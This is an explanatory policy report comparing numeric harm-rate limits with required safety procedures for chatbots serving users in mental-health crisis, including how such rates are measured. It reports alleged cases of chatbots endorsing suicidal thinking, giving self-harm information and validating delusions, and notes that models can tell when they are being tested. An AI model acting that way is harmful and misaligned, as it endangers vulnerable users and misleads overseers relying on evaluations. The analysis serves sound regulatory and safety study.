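# Numeric limits on harmful chatbot responses versus required safety procedures in mental-health law

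## The harms at issue and two ways to write a rule

Since 2025, US states have begun to regulate what chatbots do when users are in distress. These chatbots run on large language models, AI systems trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. Some are general assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Others are companion chatbots, which can sustain a human-like social relationship with a user (each law defines the term a little differently). One example is Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented personalities. People talk to both kinds of chatbot about loneliness, panic and suicidal thoughts. Many Americans cannot afford therapy, and even insured patients often wait months for an appointment, according to Stanford HAI's *The Complexities of Governing Mental Health AI* (2026), a summary of a workshop of researchers, clinicians, developers and policymakers.

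A legislature that wants to protect these users can limit how often a chatbot responds harmfully or require the company to take specific precautions. Which approach makes sense depends largely on the harm, because some harms are much easier to count than others.

### Four kinds of failure

The most obvious failure is a response that encourages a user to self-harm or helps them do it. Most public accounts of this come from lawsuits, so they are allegations. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI. According to The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs allege, among other things, that ChatGPT endorsed suicidal thinking and gave people information on how to harm themselves. A reader can usually tell that such a response is harmful from that response alone.

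A chatbot can also fail by carrying on as normal when the user is showing signs of crisis. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in April 2026, alleges that the boy told ChatGPT he planned to have posts appear on his social media after his death, and that the chatbot went along with it (San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). Helping someone schedule posts is an ordinary service. It would be a failure here because of what the user had disclosed, so judging the reply requires reading the messages before it. Stanford HAI refers to research in which general-purpose chatbots commonly missed warning signs.

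Chatbots can also affirm delusions, false beliefs that a person holds on to against the evidence, often during psychosis or mania. The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former tech worker who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a federal judge allowed the suit to go ahead in April 2026, but the ruling was about whether two parallel suits could both proceed and did not address what ChatGPT did to Soelberg. Such allegations involve sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with and validate the user. Sycophancy can also harm people without psychosis. Stanford HAI notes that constant reassurance can reinforce the compulsion in people with obsessive-compulsive disorder.

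Unhealthy reliance is the hardest of the four harms to trace to a single message. A user might withdraw from family over several months even though every reply was kind and sensible. Dignum, Ericson and Tucker (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Not Therapists. Reducing Harm Requires Regulation*, argue that companies design chatbots to mimic empathy and to be available at any hour, which leads people to confide in and bond with them. Stanford HAI adds that a business has little incentive to discourage overuse if it earns more when users stay longer. If that is right, reliance is partly a result of the product working as intended, and a count of bad responses would mostly miss it.

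### The deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Two deaths did much to bring these failures to legislators' attention. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with Character.AI chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) reports her allegations that Character.AI lacked proper safeguards and that the platform did not respond adequately when her son began to express thoughts of self-harm. In September 2025 she told Congress that the platform had no mechanism to protect him, according to CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide linked to Character.AI*. The defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle on undisclosed terms, so the case ended without a finding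 on whether the chatbot caused his death. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who also died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They allege that ChatGPT gave their son detailed suicide instructions. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) describes the company's court filing, which said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The case is part of the coordinated California proceeding, which had grown to 33 lawsuits by December 2026.

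If OpenAI's figure is accurate, ChatGPT repeatedly did what a rule on crisis referrals (messages that direct the user to a hotline or another crisis service) would require, and Raine still died. His parents' allegation could also be accurate, since a chatbot can refer someone to a hotline in one reply and help him harm himself in another. ChatGPT's responses over the same months could therefore comply with a law that requires crisis referrals but violate one that limits harmful responses.

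### Why some failures are to be expected

A chatbot generates each reply rather than looking up a stored answer. At each step, the language model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next, and the software usually picks at random among the more likely ones. A different pick early on can change the rest of the reply, so two people who type the same sentence, or one person who types it twice, may get different answers. The probabilities also depend on the earlier conversation. Companies keep changing the models too, and Stanford HAI describes systems whose behaviour changes from week to week.

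A company with enough users should expect some harmful responses even if its chatbot is very good. Suppose, as an invented figure, that a chatbot gives one harmful response in every 10,000 at-risk conversations, meaning those in which the user shows signs of suicidal thinking, self-harm, psychosis, mania or another crisis. A service that handles 10,000 such conversations should expect one harmful response, and a service that handles a million should expect 100. If harmful responses are independent of each other, the first service's chance of having at least one is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 63%, and the second is almost certain to have at least one. Real failures probably aren't independent, since they may cluster in very long conversations or around particular users. Clustering would change these probabilities but not the expected counts.

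Companies can lower the rate of harmful responses by training the model differently, or by adding a classifier, an automated system that labels messages, and sending a fixed reply whenever it detects suicidal intent. The classifier also makes mistakes, however. A chatbot that refused to discuss anything related to suicide would bring the rate closer to zero, but it would turn away people it could have helped and still miss users who never say what is wrong.

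So a statute that prohibited all harmful responses would put every large service in breach almost at once. Courts can deal with individual failures afterwards, through lawsuits like those above. A legislature that wants a rule in advance that companies can obey has to either set a maximum rate of harmful responses or regulate something other than the rate.

### A numeric limit and a process duty

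A numeric harm-rate limit is a rule that a service's harmful responses may not exceed a stated share of some defined total. That share is the harm rate, also called prevalence: harmful responses divided by the total, which might be all messages or only at-risk conversations. An invented example:

> In any calendar quarter, an operator's chatbot shall not give a harmful response in more than one of every 10,000 at-risk conversations.

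The operator is the company that makes the chatbot available to users and bears the legal duties. A process duty is a rule that requires the operator to have, follow or publish a procedure, whatever rate of harm results. Again invented:

> An operator shall maintain, follow and publish a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and the protocol shall include referral to a crisis service.

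Suppose one operator publishes an excellent protocol on its website and follows it exactly, but its chatbot still responds harmfully in one in 50 at-risk conversations. Another operator has never written a protocol, but its chatbot responds harmfully in only one in 100,000. The numeric limit penalises only the first operator, while the process duty penalises only the second.

Most people would probably say that the numeric limit gave the right result in this example, which assumes that the regulator already knows both harm rates. To find these rates, a real regulator would have to decide what counts as harmful, get access to conversations, and judge enough of them to estimate how often a rare event occurs. Checking whether an operator has a protocol is quick, although checking whether the operator follows it takes longer.

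### Rules on outcomes, actions and management

Scholars of regulation have studied this choice in other industries for decades. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sort rules by whether the government steps in at the planning, acting or output stage of a firm's work. They call these types management-based, technology-based and performance-based regulation. Plainer names are management rules, action rules and outcome rules.

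| Type of rule | What the law fixes | Example outside AI | Example for chatbots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome rule | A result the firm must reach or avoid | A limit on a factory's emissions | A maximum harm rate |
| Action rule | A specific technology or step | A required pollution-control device | A hotline message when a user mentions suicide |
| Management rule | How the firm must plan for and monitor risks | A food-safety plan | A duty to write, test and update a crisis protocol |

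A numeric harm-rate limit is an outcome rule. Process duties fall into the other two rows, which are easy to confuse. When the law dictates the hotline message, the legislature decides what the right response is. When the law requires a protocol, the operator decides, and the legislature hopes that a company forced to think about the problem will find a decent answer. Reporting duties can also be management rules. Coglianese and Lazer treat mandatory disclosure as an elementary form when its purpose is to make managers pay attention to the harm.

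Food safety is their clearest example of a management rule. US inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began to require meat and poultry plants to list the hazards at each stage of processing and identify the points where they could control them. Each plant must set its own limit for each point, monitor it, correct any breach and keep records. The inspector reviews the plan and the records, and can take samples. A chatbot operator under a comparable rule would list the ways a conversation can go wrong, choose where to intervene, and log what happened.

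Outcome rules are attractive because they let firms find the cheapest way to reach the goal and don't write today's technology into law. In Coglianese and Lazer's framework, they are viable when the government can cheaply measure the harm itself or something that closely tracks it. Action rules are viable when firms are similar and their technology is stable, because one prescription will then suit most of them. The case for management rules is strongest when measurement is expensive and firms are varied or changing quickly.

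Coglianese (2017) notes in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* that the reasons for preferring outcome rules remain largely theoretical, and that such rules can work badly when regulators cannot adequately define, measure or monitor performance. Two of his examples appear in The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017). In one, monitoring failed, and Volkswagen evaded US limits on nitrogen oxide emissions for seven years. In the other, the standard was poorly defined. Regulators required medicine containers that children could not open, and manufacturers complied, but adults also found the containers hard to open. Some left them open out of frustration, which increased the risk of poisoning.

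Management rules also have a weakness, which is that a firm may write a plan and then ignore it. Coglianese and Lazer model this choice. Let M be what a firm gains from carrying out its plan, a negative number if the plan loses money, and let P be the penalty it expects for ignoring the plan. Once the plan exists, a self-interested firm carries it out only if M is greater than −P. When M is positive, the government need only require planning. Massachusetts did roughly this with toxic chemicals. Its law required large users to write reduction plans but not to follow them, and about 80% of surveyed facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. Using fewer chemicals can save money, but it is much less obvious that a good crisis protocol makes money for a chatbot operator, particularly if it cuts short the conversations that keep users on the service. If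 M is negative, requiring the operator only to publish a protocol does little. The law also has to require the operator to follow it, with an expected penalty greater than what the operator would lose by doing so.

### Which conditions chatbots meet

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, use this reasoning to favor management rules for AI. They argue that AI products vary too much and change too quickly for a regulator to prescribe either designs or results. Setting a well-specified limit on outputs will often be difficult, because the outputs of concern may be too numerous, too hard to define or practically impossible for an outsider to monitor. As evidence that management rules can reduce harm, they cite declines in toxic air pollution in states with prevention-planning laws and in foodborne illness after the food-safety rules. This evidence comes from other fields and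 does not show that management rules work for chatbots.

Their argument is about AI in general, but a harm-rate limit for people in crisis would cover a much narrower task. Coglianese and Crum allow that regulators could set performance tests for AI with a narrow, well-defined job, such as a car's automated braking. One can argue that responding to a suicidal user is closer to that kind of job than to the rest of what a chatbot does. Coglianese and Crum also make an exception for action rules. Where a risk is well specified, as when a user asks for instructions for self-harm, they say a regulation might require the chatbot to give information about a crisis hotline.

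The braking comparison is imperfect because a test track can reproduce an emergency stop fairly well, while the highest-stakes chatbot conversations, Stanford HAI reports, are rare and hard to simulate. It adds that the real ones are mostly stored on companies' servers, with no meaningful arrangement for sharing them with regulators or independent researchers. To regulate sycophancy properly, for instance, a lawmaker would need to know how often it happens, to whom and with what effect, and nobody outside the companies can currently answer those questions. Part of this obstacle is legal, and a statute could make measurement easier by compelling access to the data.

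A second gap is that, even with perfect access, a harm rate counts harmful responses rather than the injuries and deaths lawmakers care about. A limit on that rate is useful only to the extent that fewer harmful responses mean fewer people hurt. That link is likely stronger for responses that assist self-harm than for those that gradually make users reliant on the chatbot.

### What legislators have chosen so far

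New York and California enacted companion-chatbot laws in 2025, and ten more states had followed by September 2026. These laws rely on procedures such as crisis protocols, hotline referrals and reports. State legislators have introduced more than 140 bills on AI in mental health, by Stanford HAI's count, and the provisions they pass most often include transparency requirements, crisis response mechanisms, data protection and parental controls for minors. Legislators can write all of these provisions without knowing any company's harm rate, which may be part of why the provisions pass. One Chinese national standard does set numeric pass rates, but for generated content in general.

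Some numeric limits in this debate apply to chatbot use rather than harm rates. Dignum and colleagues, for example, call for "daily caps" on chatbots, meaning a maximum number of interactions per user per day. Such a cap is an action rule aimed at reliance, and an operator could comply fully while its chatbot gave harmful answers in every conversation the cap allowed.

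## How the rate of harmful responses is measured

Measuring a harm rate takes several steps, from defining a harmful response to estimating the error in the result. AI companies already do much of this for their own purposes, so real figures are available.

### Which responses count as harmful

Existing measurements define failure differently. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) counted responses that did not fully comply with the company's internal guides to good behaviour. A reply could presumably fail that test without containing anything dangerous, for example by never mentioning a helpline. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), also written by OpenAI staff, used a narrower category, unsafe assistance involving self-harm or suicide. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and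 colleagues, 2026) audited Ash, a mental-health support chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs four of the paper's six authors. The audit counted a failure when a user showed signs of risk and nothing in the product offered crisis resources. By that definition, ChatGPT might have a good record even in its conversations with Adam Raine, given the referrals that OpenAI counted in them.

The measured rate of harmful responses can range from zero to more than half, depending on how harm is defined. Stamatis and colleagues also asked several models 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each, and recorded how often each model answered directly. GPT-5 did so 54.4% of the time, a figure they include in a range described as enabling or harmful content. But the questions come from an earlier RAND study in which clinicians rated them by risk, and some are innocuous. *AI and Suicide Prevention*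 (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, gives an example of a very-low-risk question: how many people in the United States die by suicide each year. GPT-5 always answered the very-low-risk questions directly and never did so for the six very-high-risk ones, so counting only direct answers to the most dangerous questions would give a harm rate of 0%.

A definition of a harmful response also has to say how much of the user's history a judge reads. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes cases in which one conversation contains subtle signs of harmful intent and a later one contains a request that looks ordinary by itself. A judge who reads only the later conversation will pass a reply that they would fail if they had read both. Saltz and Leibowicz list five possible units of analysis: a single turn,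 a conversation, several sessions, the whole account, and signals from outside the product. Judges catch more harmful responses when they use the wider units, but someone has to read more about a distressed person's private life.

### What to divide by

The study of Ash found three conversations out of 20,000 in which a user mentioned self-injury and received no crisis resources. That is 0.015% of all conversations, but 0.38% of the roughly 790 sessions that an AI judge had flagged for possible suicide or self-injury content. The second rate is 25 times the first, though both count the same three failures.

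The rate also depends on whether harm is counted per reply, per conversation or per user. Suppose that each reply to a user in crisis has a 1% chance of being harmful, independently of the others. If every conversation has 40 such replies, about 33% of conversations (1 − 0.99^40) would be expected to contain at least one harmful reply. The rate per user would be higher still among people who come back every night.

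A harm rate calculated over all messages depends partly on who is using the chatbot. If an operator gains many new users who want help with spreadsheets, its harm rate falls, even though suicidal users get the same treatment as before. The rate rises again if the new users leave. Williams and colleagues saw rates of bad behaviour drift while OpenAI was serving a single model. For the median category, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than it changed from one model to the next. They caution that OpenAI also adjusted the models' instructions during those periods, so the drift is not due only to changes in who was using ChatGPT.

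Dividing the number of harmful responses by the number of at-risk conversations keeps unrelated conversations, such as requests for spreadsheet help, from lowering the rate. The result is closer to what a worried parent wants to know, which is what happens when someone in trouble talks to the chatbot. However, someone has to identify the at-risk conversations first.

### OpenAI's figures of October 2025

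In October 2025 OpenAI gave estimates of how many ChatGPT users were at risk and how much its model had improved since August. The figures cover three areas:

| Area | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Fall in non-compliant responses, production traffic | Compliance on hard tests, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 77% → 91% |
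| Psychosis and mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 27% → 92% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% | 50% → 97% |

None of these figures is a harm rate, though news reports and policy papers could easily mistake them for one. The first two columns describe users, not the replies they got. They also differ in what they count. For suicide, the user figure covers explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the October share of 0.15% still held, about 1.35 million people a week would show explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent.

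The third column, on production traffic (real conversations with users), gives relative reductions. OpenAI did not give the starting rate, so a 65% reduction could mean a fall from 100 failures per million messages to 35, or from 10,000 to 3,500. The last column comes from offline evaluations, which test the model on prepared prompts. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to make the model fail, and it warns that the error rates are not representative of production traffic. Multiplying the 9% failure rate on hard suicide prompts by the 0.05% of messages that show suicidal signs therefore doesn't give a reliable failure rate for real use. The result, 45 failures per million messages, would be correct only if suicidal users' conversations were typically as difficult for the model as the test prompts.

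OpenAI also had psychiatrists and psychologists compare more than 1,800 responses from the new model and older ones. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT-4o, an earlier default model. These figures, too, are relative reductions on difficult cases.

### Absolute rates in production traffic

Absolute rates arrived in July 2026, when Williams and colleagues published results for four releases in the GPT-5 series. They took de-identified ChatGPT conversations, about 200,000 for each of the first three models and 700,000 for the last, and had another AI model grade the final reply in each. Next to the production rates they reported results on what OpenAI calls Challenging Prompts, real prompts that had previously made a model misbehave. These are the figures for unsafe assistance with suicide or self-harm:

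| Model (Thinking version) | Unsafe on hard prompts | Unsafe in production traffic, per 100,000 replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 5.1% | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 7.2% | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3% | 3.7 |

At least the company that holds the conversations can measure the rate that a numeric limit would regulate. The fall from 5.6 flagged replies per 100,000 for GPT-5 to 3.7 for GPT-5.4 may well be due to chance, because the rates are based on only about 11 and 26 flagged replies. The 95% interval runs from roughly 2.7 to 9.8 per 100,000 for GPT-5 and from 2.4 to 5.4 for GPT-5.4. For emotional reliance, the rate of replies that encouraged harmful dependency rose from 12.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 (about 25 flagged replies) to 32.1 for GPT-5.4 (about 225), an increase that chance in the sampling can't explain.

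The sample also leaves out many ChatGPT conversations. It covers only the Thinking models, which reason at length before they answer, and only users who let OpenAI train on their data. Williams and colleagues also excluded conversations with attachments and Temporary Chats, a more private mode that people may choose for the kind of conversations at issue here.

The same team mainly wanted to forecast these rates before a release. In their method, called deployment simulation, they take real conversations with the old model, remove the last reply, have the new model write a replacement, and grade it. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rate later observed in production. For self-harm with GPT-5.4, the forecast was 5.5 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 3.7. The largest error was a factor of 21, in a category unrelated to mental health.

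OpenAI also puts such forecasts into its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. It regarded the first ones, for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, as experimental. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) predicted that the main model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would give disallowed mental-health responses in about 0.02% of turns, down from 0.03% for GPT-5.5. That is 20 per 100,000, about four times what Williams and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4 in their category for delusional, manic and paranoid beliefs. This difference does not show that ChatGPT had become four times worse. OpenAI had changed its simulation pipeline too much since the previous card to check that card's forecasts fairly, and it warns that its automatic labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour.

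Outsiders can run the simulation with public data, though less accurately. Williams and colleagues repeated it with WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. Averaged across all their categories, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's own recent data. But at a rate of 3.7 per 100,000, the 100,000 WildChat conversations they used for each model would yield only about four cases of unsafe self-harm assistance, too few to tell a good model from a mediocre one.

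### Why hard tests are a poor substitute

Most published figures are still scores on hard tests, and one model can have several. Anthropic reports three for Claude Opus 4.5, launched in November 2025. The model responded appropriately 98.6% of the time when a single message showed clear risk, and 86% of the time in longer test conversations. In the third test, it took over real conversations that older Claude models had sometimes handled badly, and responded appropriately in 91% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 98.7%, 78% and 73% on the same tests, so the gap between the two models ranged from 0.1 to 18 percentage points depending on the test.

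Tests also tend to cover the model alone, without the safeguards a company adds to its product. Anthropic ran these evaluations without the system prompt, the instructions Claude receives before each conversation on its website, and without the banner that shows helplines. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, did worse than earlier models in some discussions of suicide and self-harm, and that changes to the website's system prompt had largely fixed the problem. The test score would therefore overstate the failures on Anthropic's site, but it might be about right for another company's chatbot built on the same model without those instructions.

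OpenAI's simulated tests and real-user trials have given different results. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's system card for the August 2026 update that replaced ChatGPT's everyday models, reports that the share of safe replies in simulated conversations about self-harm fell from 0.967 for the previous model to 0.901 for the new GPT-5.6 Sol. Failures tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. Yet trials with real users showed no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, and OpenAI said it would look into the discrepancy. A regulator with only the simulated score might have blocked the release. That would not clearly have been wrong, because real-user trials are also imprecise. OpenAI says in *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) that its online measurements have "wide error bars" because undesired responses are so rare and the trials fairly small.

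Scores can shift between publications too. In an October 2025 system-card addendum, OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5 had raised its score on conversations showing suicidal or self-harm intent from 0.874 to 0.933. In the GPT-5.1 card a few weeks later, the August and October versions of GPT-5 both scored 0.893 on a benchmark with the same name. OpenAI cautions that its measuring tools change and that later results may not be comparable with earlier ones. Under a statute that named such a benchmark, whether the update helped would have depended on which publication was used.

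Williams and colleagues tested how well the hard prompts predict changes in production, using 13 cases in which the production rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The hard prompts predicted the direction of change correctly in seven cases, about the rate expected by chance, while deployment simulation did so in 12. One possible reason is that models can detect when they are being tested. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from production.

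Hard tests remain useful to companies because failures on them are common enough to count. A thousand difficult prompts will show whether a change to the model helped with those prompts, while a thousand ordinary messages will almost certainly contain no failures. OpenAI still publishes results from these tests. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on every safety evaluation, and repeats that the error rates are not representative of production traffic.

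### What a classifier's errors do to a rare event

An operator needs a classifier to measure the rate in production traffic, because there are too many messages for people to read. If a chatbot receives a million messages and 0.05% of them show signs of suicidality, as in OpenAI's estimate, that is 500 messages. If 1% (an invented figure) of those 500 get a harmful response, the rate is 5 harmful responses per million messages.

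Suppose an operator runs a classifier over a million responses, five of which are harmful. The classifier catches 90% of harmful responses (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 99.9% of harmless ones unflagged (its specificity). On average, it flags 4.5 of the five harmful responses and about 1,000 of the 999,995 harmless ones. About one flag in 220 is correct, so an operator that reported the flagged share as its harm rate would overstate that rate 200-fold. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

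If the classifier's error rates are known, there is a standard correction. The flagged share is made up of real cases caught and harmless cases wrongly flagged:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the flagged share is about 0.0010045. The numerator is 0.0010045 + 0.999 − 1 = 0.0000045, and the denominator is 0.899. Dividing them gives about 0.000005, or 5 per million, which matches the true rate in the example.

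But the formula is reliable only if the specificity is known extremely precisely. If it is 99.89% rather than 99.9%, the classifier produces 100 more false flags per million responses, twenty times the real number of harmful responses. An operator who still enters 99.9% will calculate a rate of about 116 per million. If the specificity is really 99.91%, the same operator will calculate minus 106 per million. Estimating the specificity to within 0.01 percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take about 380,000 harmless responses that someone had checked by other means, and the error in the calculated rate could still be this large.

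The same problem affects the production rates from Williams and colleagues, who report what their AI grader flagged and acknowledge that it may be imperfect. The grader flagged only 3.7 replies per 100,000 for self-harm, so its specificity must be at least about 99.996%, sampling error aside. But even a specificity of 99.997% would produce three false flags per 100,000, most of the total. If 50 messages in 100,000 show suicidal signs and 3.7 replies in 100,000 are unsafe, then about 7% of suicidal messages get an unsafe reply. It would be strange for GPT-5.4 to fail that often with ordinary at-risk users and only 1.3% of the time on prompts that OpenAI picked for their difficulty. This gives some reason to suspect false flags, but unsafe answers to people who showed no distress, or differences between the two sets of users, could also explain the gap. The grader may also have missed unsafe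 replies, which would make the true rate higher.

A more reliable method uses the classifier only to narrow the search. People then read all of the roughly 1,000 flagged responses per million and count the four or five that are harmful. The false flags no longer distort the rate, though they take time to read. The remaining errors are the 10% of harmful responses that the classifier missed and any mistakes the readers make.

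### How many clean responses show a low rate

Even with perfect detection, ruling out a rare failure takes a lot of data. Suppose a regulator draws n responses at random and finds nothing harmful. If the true rate of harmful responses is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, that value is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

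To show that fewer than 5 per million of all messages are harmful, reviewers need to check 600,000 messages and find no harmful ones, since 3/600,000 is 5 per million. To show that the rate is below 1% of at-risk conversations, they need to check only 300 conversations and find no harmful responses. At one minute each, one person would need 10,000 hours to check the messages, about five years of full-time work, and five hours to check the conversations.

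Both samples are large enough only if they contain no failures, but an operator that meets the limit may still have one. If the true rate is half the limit, the chance of a sample with no failures is only about 22%. After a single failure, the regulator would need about 950,000 messages or 470 at-risk conversations to reach the same conclusion. To have a 95% chance of passing the original test, an operator would need a true rate nearly sixty times lower than the limit. A larger sample that permits a few failures would be fairer to operators whose true rate is well below the limit but not that low.

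The sample also has to be random, with each case independent of the rest. Failures may cluster in long conversations, so a regulator learns much less from ten replies in one long conversation than from ten replies to ten different people.

Judging only 300 at-risk messages takes about as much data as judging a random sample of 600,000. At a prevalence of 0.05%, a sample of that size contains about 300 at-risk messages, and a classifier has to find them among the other 599,700. This method requires far fewer judgments, but it relies on the classifier to pick the right 300.

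### Finding at-risk conversations without bias

That selection can go wrong in two ways. First, it can include people who aren't at risk. Suppose a classifier with the same 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity searches a million messages, 500 of which are at-risk. It finds 450 of them and wrongly flags about 1,000 others, such as song lyrics or questions for an essay. If 1% of the at-risk messages get harmful responses and none of the others do, the measured rate among the 1,450 flagged messages is 0.31%. The operator could have a true rate of 3% and still appear to meet a 1% limit. Human readers can fix this by removing the false flags before anyone judges the responses.

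Missed cases are harder to deal with, because they are probably not a random selection of at-risk users. Both the classifier and the chatbot can easily detect that someone is at risk when they say outright that they want to die. Both are more likely to miss someone who hints at it, or who thinks about death without any plan. Suppose the classifier finds the 450 plainest of 500 at-risk messages and misses the 50 subtlest, and that harmful responses follow 0.5% of the messages it finds and 5.5% of those it misses. The true rate is 1%, but the measured rate is 0.5%, because the classifier missed a tenth of the messages and with them more than half of the harmful responses. An operator could cause this undercount on purpose, but it can also happen to one that is doing its best.

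The audit of Ash was careful but may still have missed cases. Stamatis and colleagues calibrated an AI judge against clinical psychologists' ratings, then ran it four times over every sampled conversation. They compared its flags with those of Ash's own, separate safety classifier, and two psychologists read the conversations that only the judge had flagged. In the first 10,000 conversations, a flag in one of the four runs was enough to send a conversation for review, but in the second 10,000 it took three. Nobody read the conversations that neither system had flagged, and the stricter threshold in the second half probably caused a few more cases to be missed. Stamatis and colleagues therefore call their figure of 0.38% a lower bound. It is also based on three events, so chance alone would allow anything from about 0.1% to 1.1%.

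To estimate how many harmful messages a classifier misses, an auditor has to review conversations it didn't flag. In the example above, the 50 missed messages sit among almost a million others, or one in every 20,000, so a simple random sample would contain mostly harmless messages. Stratified sampling is more efficient. The auditor samples heavily from messages that the classifier scored as somewhat suspicious and lightly from the rest, then weights each message by how unlikely it was to be picked, so that one with a 1-in-100 chance of selection counts as 100. Williams and colleagues suggest this approach for rare failures in general. It works well if the missed messages mostly have somewhat suspicious scores. If many of them have low scores, the estimate will depend on a few heavily weighted messages and vary widely between samples.

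No method will identify every at-risk user, because some never type anything that reveals their risk. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that past suicide attempts and self-injury are the best predictors of future risk, and that most AI systems have no access to that history.

### Judges who agree

Once the regulator has its 300 conversations, someone has to judge which responses were harmful. Clinicians who rated responses about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance for OpenAI agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. This is less agreement than it sounds, because two people deciding by coin toss would agree half the time.

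Suppose for simplicity that every response has one correct rating and that clinicians make errors independently and at the same rate. Agreement of 71% to 77% then implies that each clinician is wrong about 13% to 18% of the time. Clinicians with that error rate cannot verify a 1% limit. Even a much more accurate judge would be unreliable for the zero-failure test. If the judge wrongly marked 1% of good responses as harmful, a chatbot that gave 300 flawless responses would have a 0.99^300, or about 5%, chance of passing.

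This overstates the difficulty in one respect, because OpenAI's clinicians were rating responses in serious and often difficult situations and would surely agree more about typical ones. They would probably also agree more on whether a reply contains instructions for self-harm, which is close to a matter of fact, than on whether it showed the right amount of warmth to a frightened person, which good clinicians dispute. A rate that counted only replies containing such instructions would be easier to defend in court but would leave out much of what worries clinicians about chatbots.

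Panels help with borderline cases. In the Ash audit, a third psychologist decided when the first two disagreed. AI judges make it practical to rate many more responses, and a fixed model with fixed instructions is at least more consistent than a group of clinicians, though Stamatis and colleagues evidently thought one run was not enough. But people still set the standard an AI judge applies. If clinicians split three to one on a type of response, the developer has to pick a side when writing the judge's instructions. The judge will then apply that choice to millions of replies, and its ratings won't show that the clinicians disagreed.

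Each company currently measures its own systems against its own rubrics. Saltz and Leibowicz report that participants at a March 2026 workshop, who included AI company staff, clinicians and people who had been suicidal, broadly agreed that this is not good enough. The participants wanted shared benchmarks soon. They also discussed having a trusted third party hold sensitive conversations and share them with researchers, so that two teams could judge the same responses and see whether they get the same rate.

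## What a numeric limit must specify, and China's example

A company that measures harm for its own purposes can choose its own definitions, but a law that sets a numeric limit has to fix them, because an operator accused of a breach will dispute whatever the statute leaves open. For example, a hypothetical rule might bar a chatbot from responding harmfully in more than one of every 10,000 at-risk conversations. That rule has a threshold and a denominator, but to enforce it, a regulator would also need to know what counts as harmful, whose measurements to use and how many conversations to check.

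### Seven choices

A complete limit would specify:

- the harm it counts, which could be only replies that assist self-harm, or could include missed warning signs, affirmed delusions and missing crisis referrals
- the denominator, such as all messages, at-risk conversations or users
- the threshold, either a fixed share or a required improvement on the operator's earlier rate
- whether the sample comes from test prompts or production traffic, and whether the judge sees the model's raw output or what the user saw
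- who measures: the operator, an outside auditor or the regulator
- the margin for sampling error
- what happens after a breach

The same threshold can be strict or meaningless depending on the other choices. Suppose an operator receives 10 million messages a month, 0.05% of them show signs of suicidality (OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT), and the statute sets a limit of 1%.

| What the 1% is a share of | What the operator may do in a month |
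| --- | --- |
| All messages | Give 100,000 harmful replies |
| At-risk messages | Give 50 harmful replies |
| Hard test prompts | Fail 10 prompts in every 1,000, with no fixed limit on real replies |

This operator receives only 5,000 at-risk messages. If the limit covered all messages, the operator could answer every at-risk message harmfully and still use only a twentieth of its allowance.

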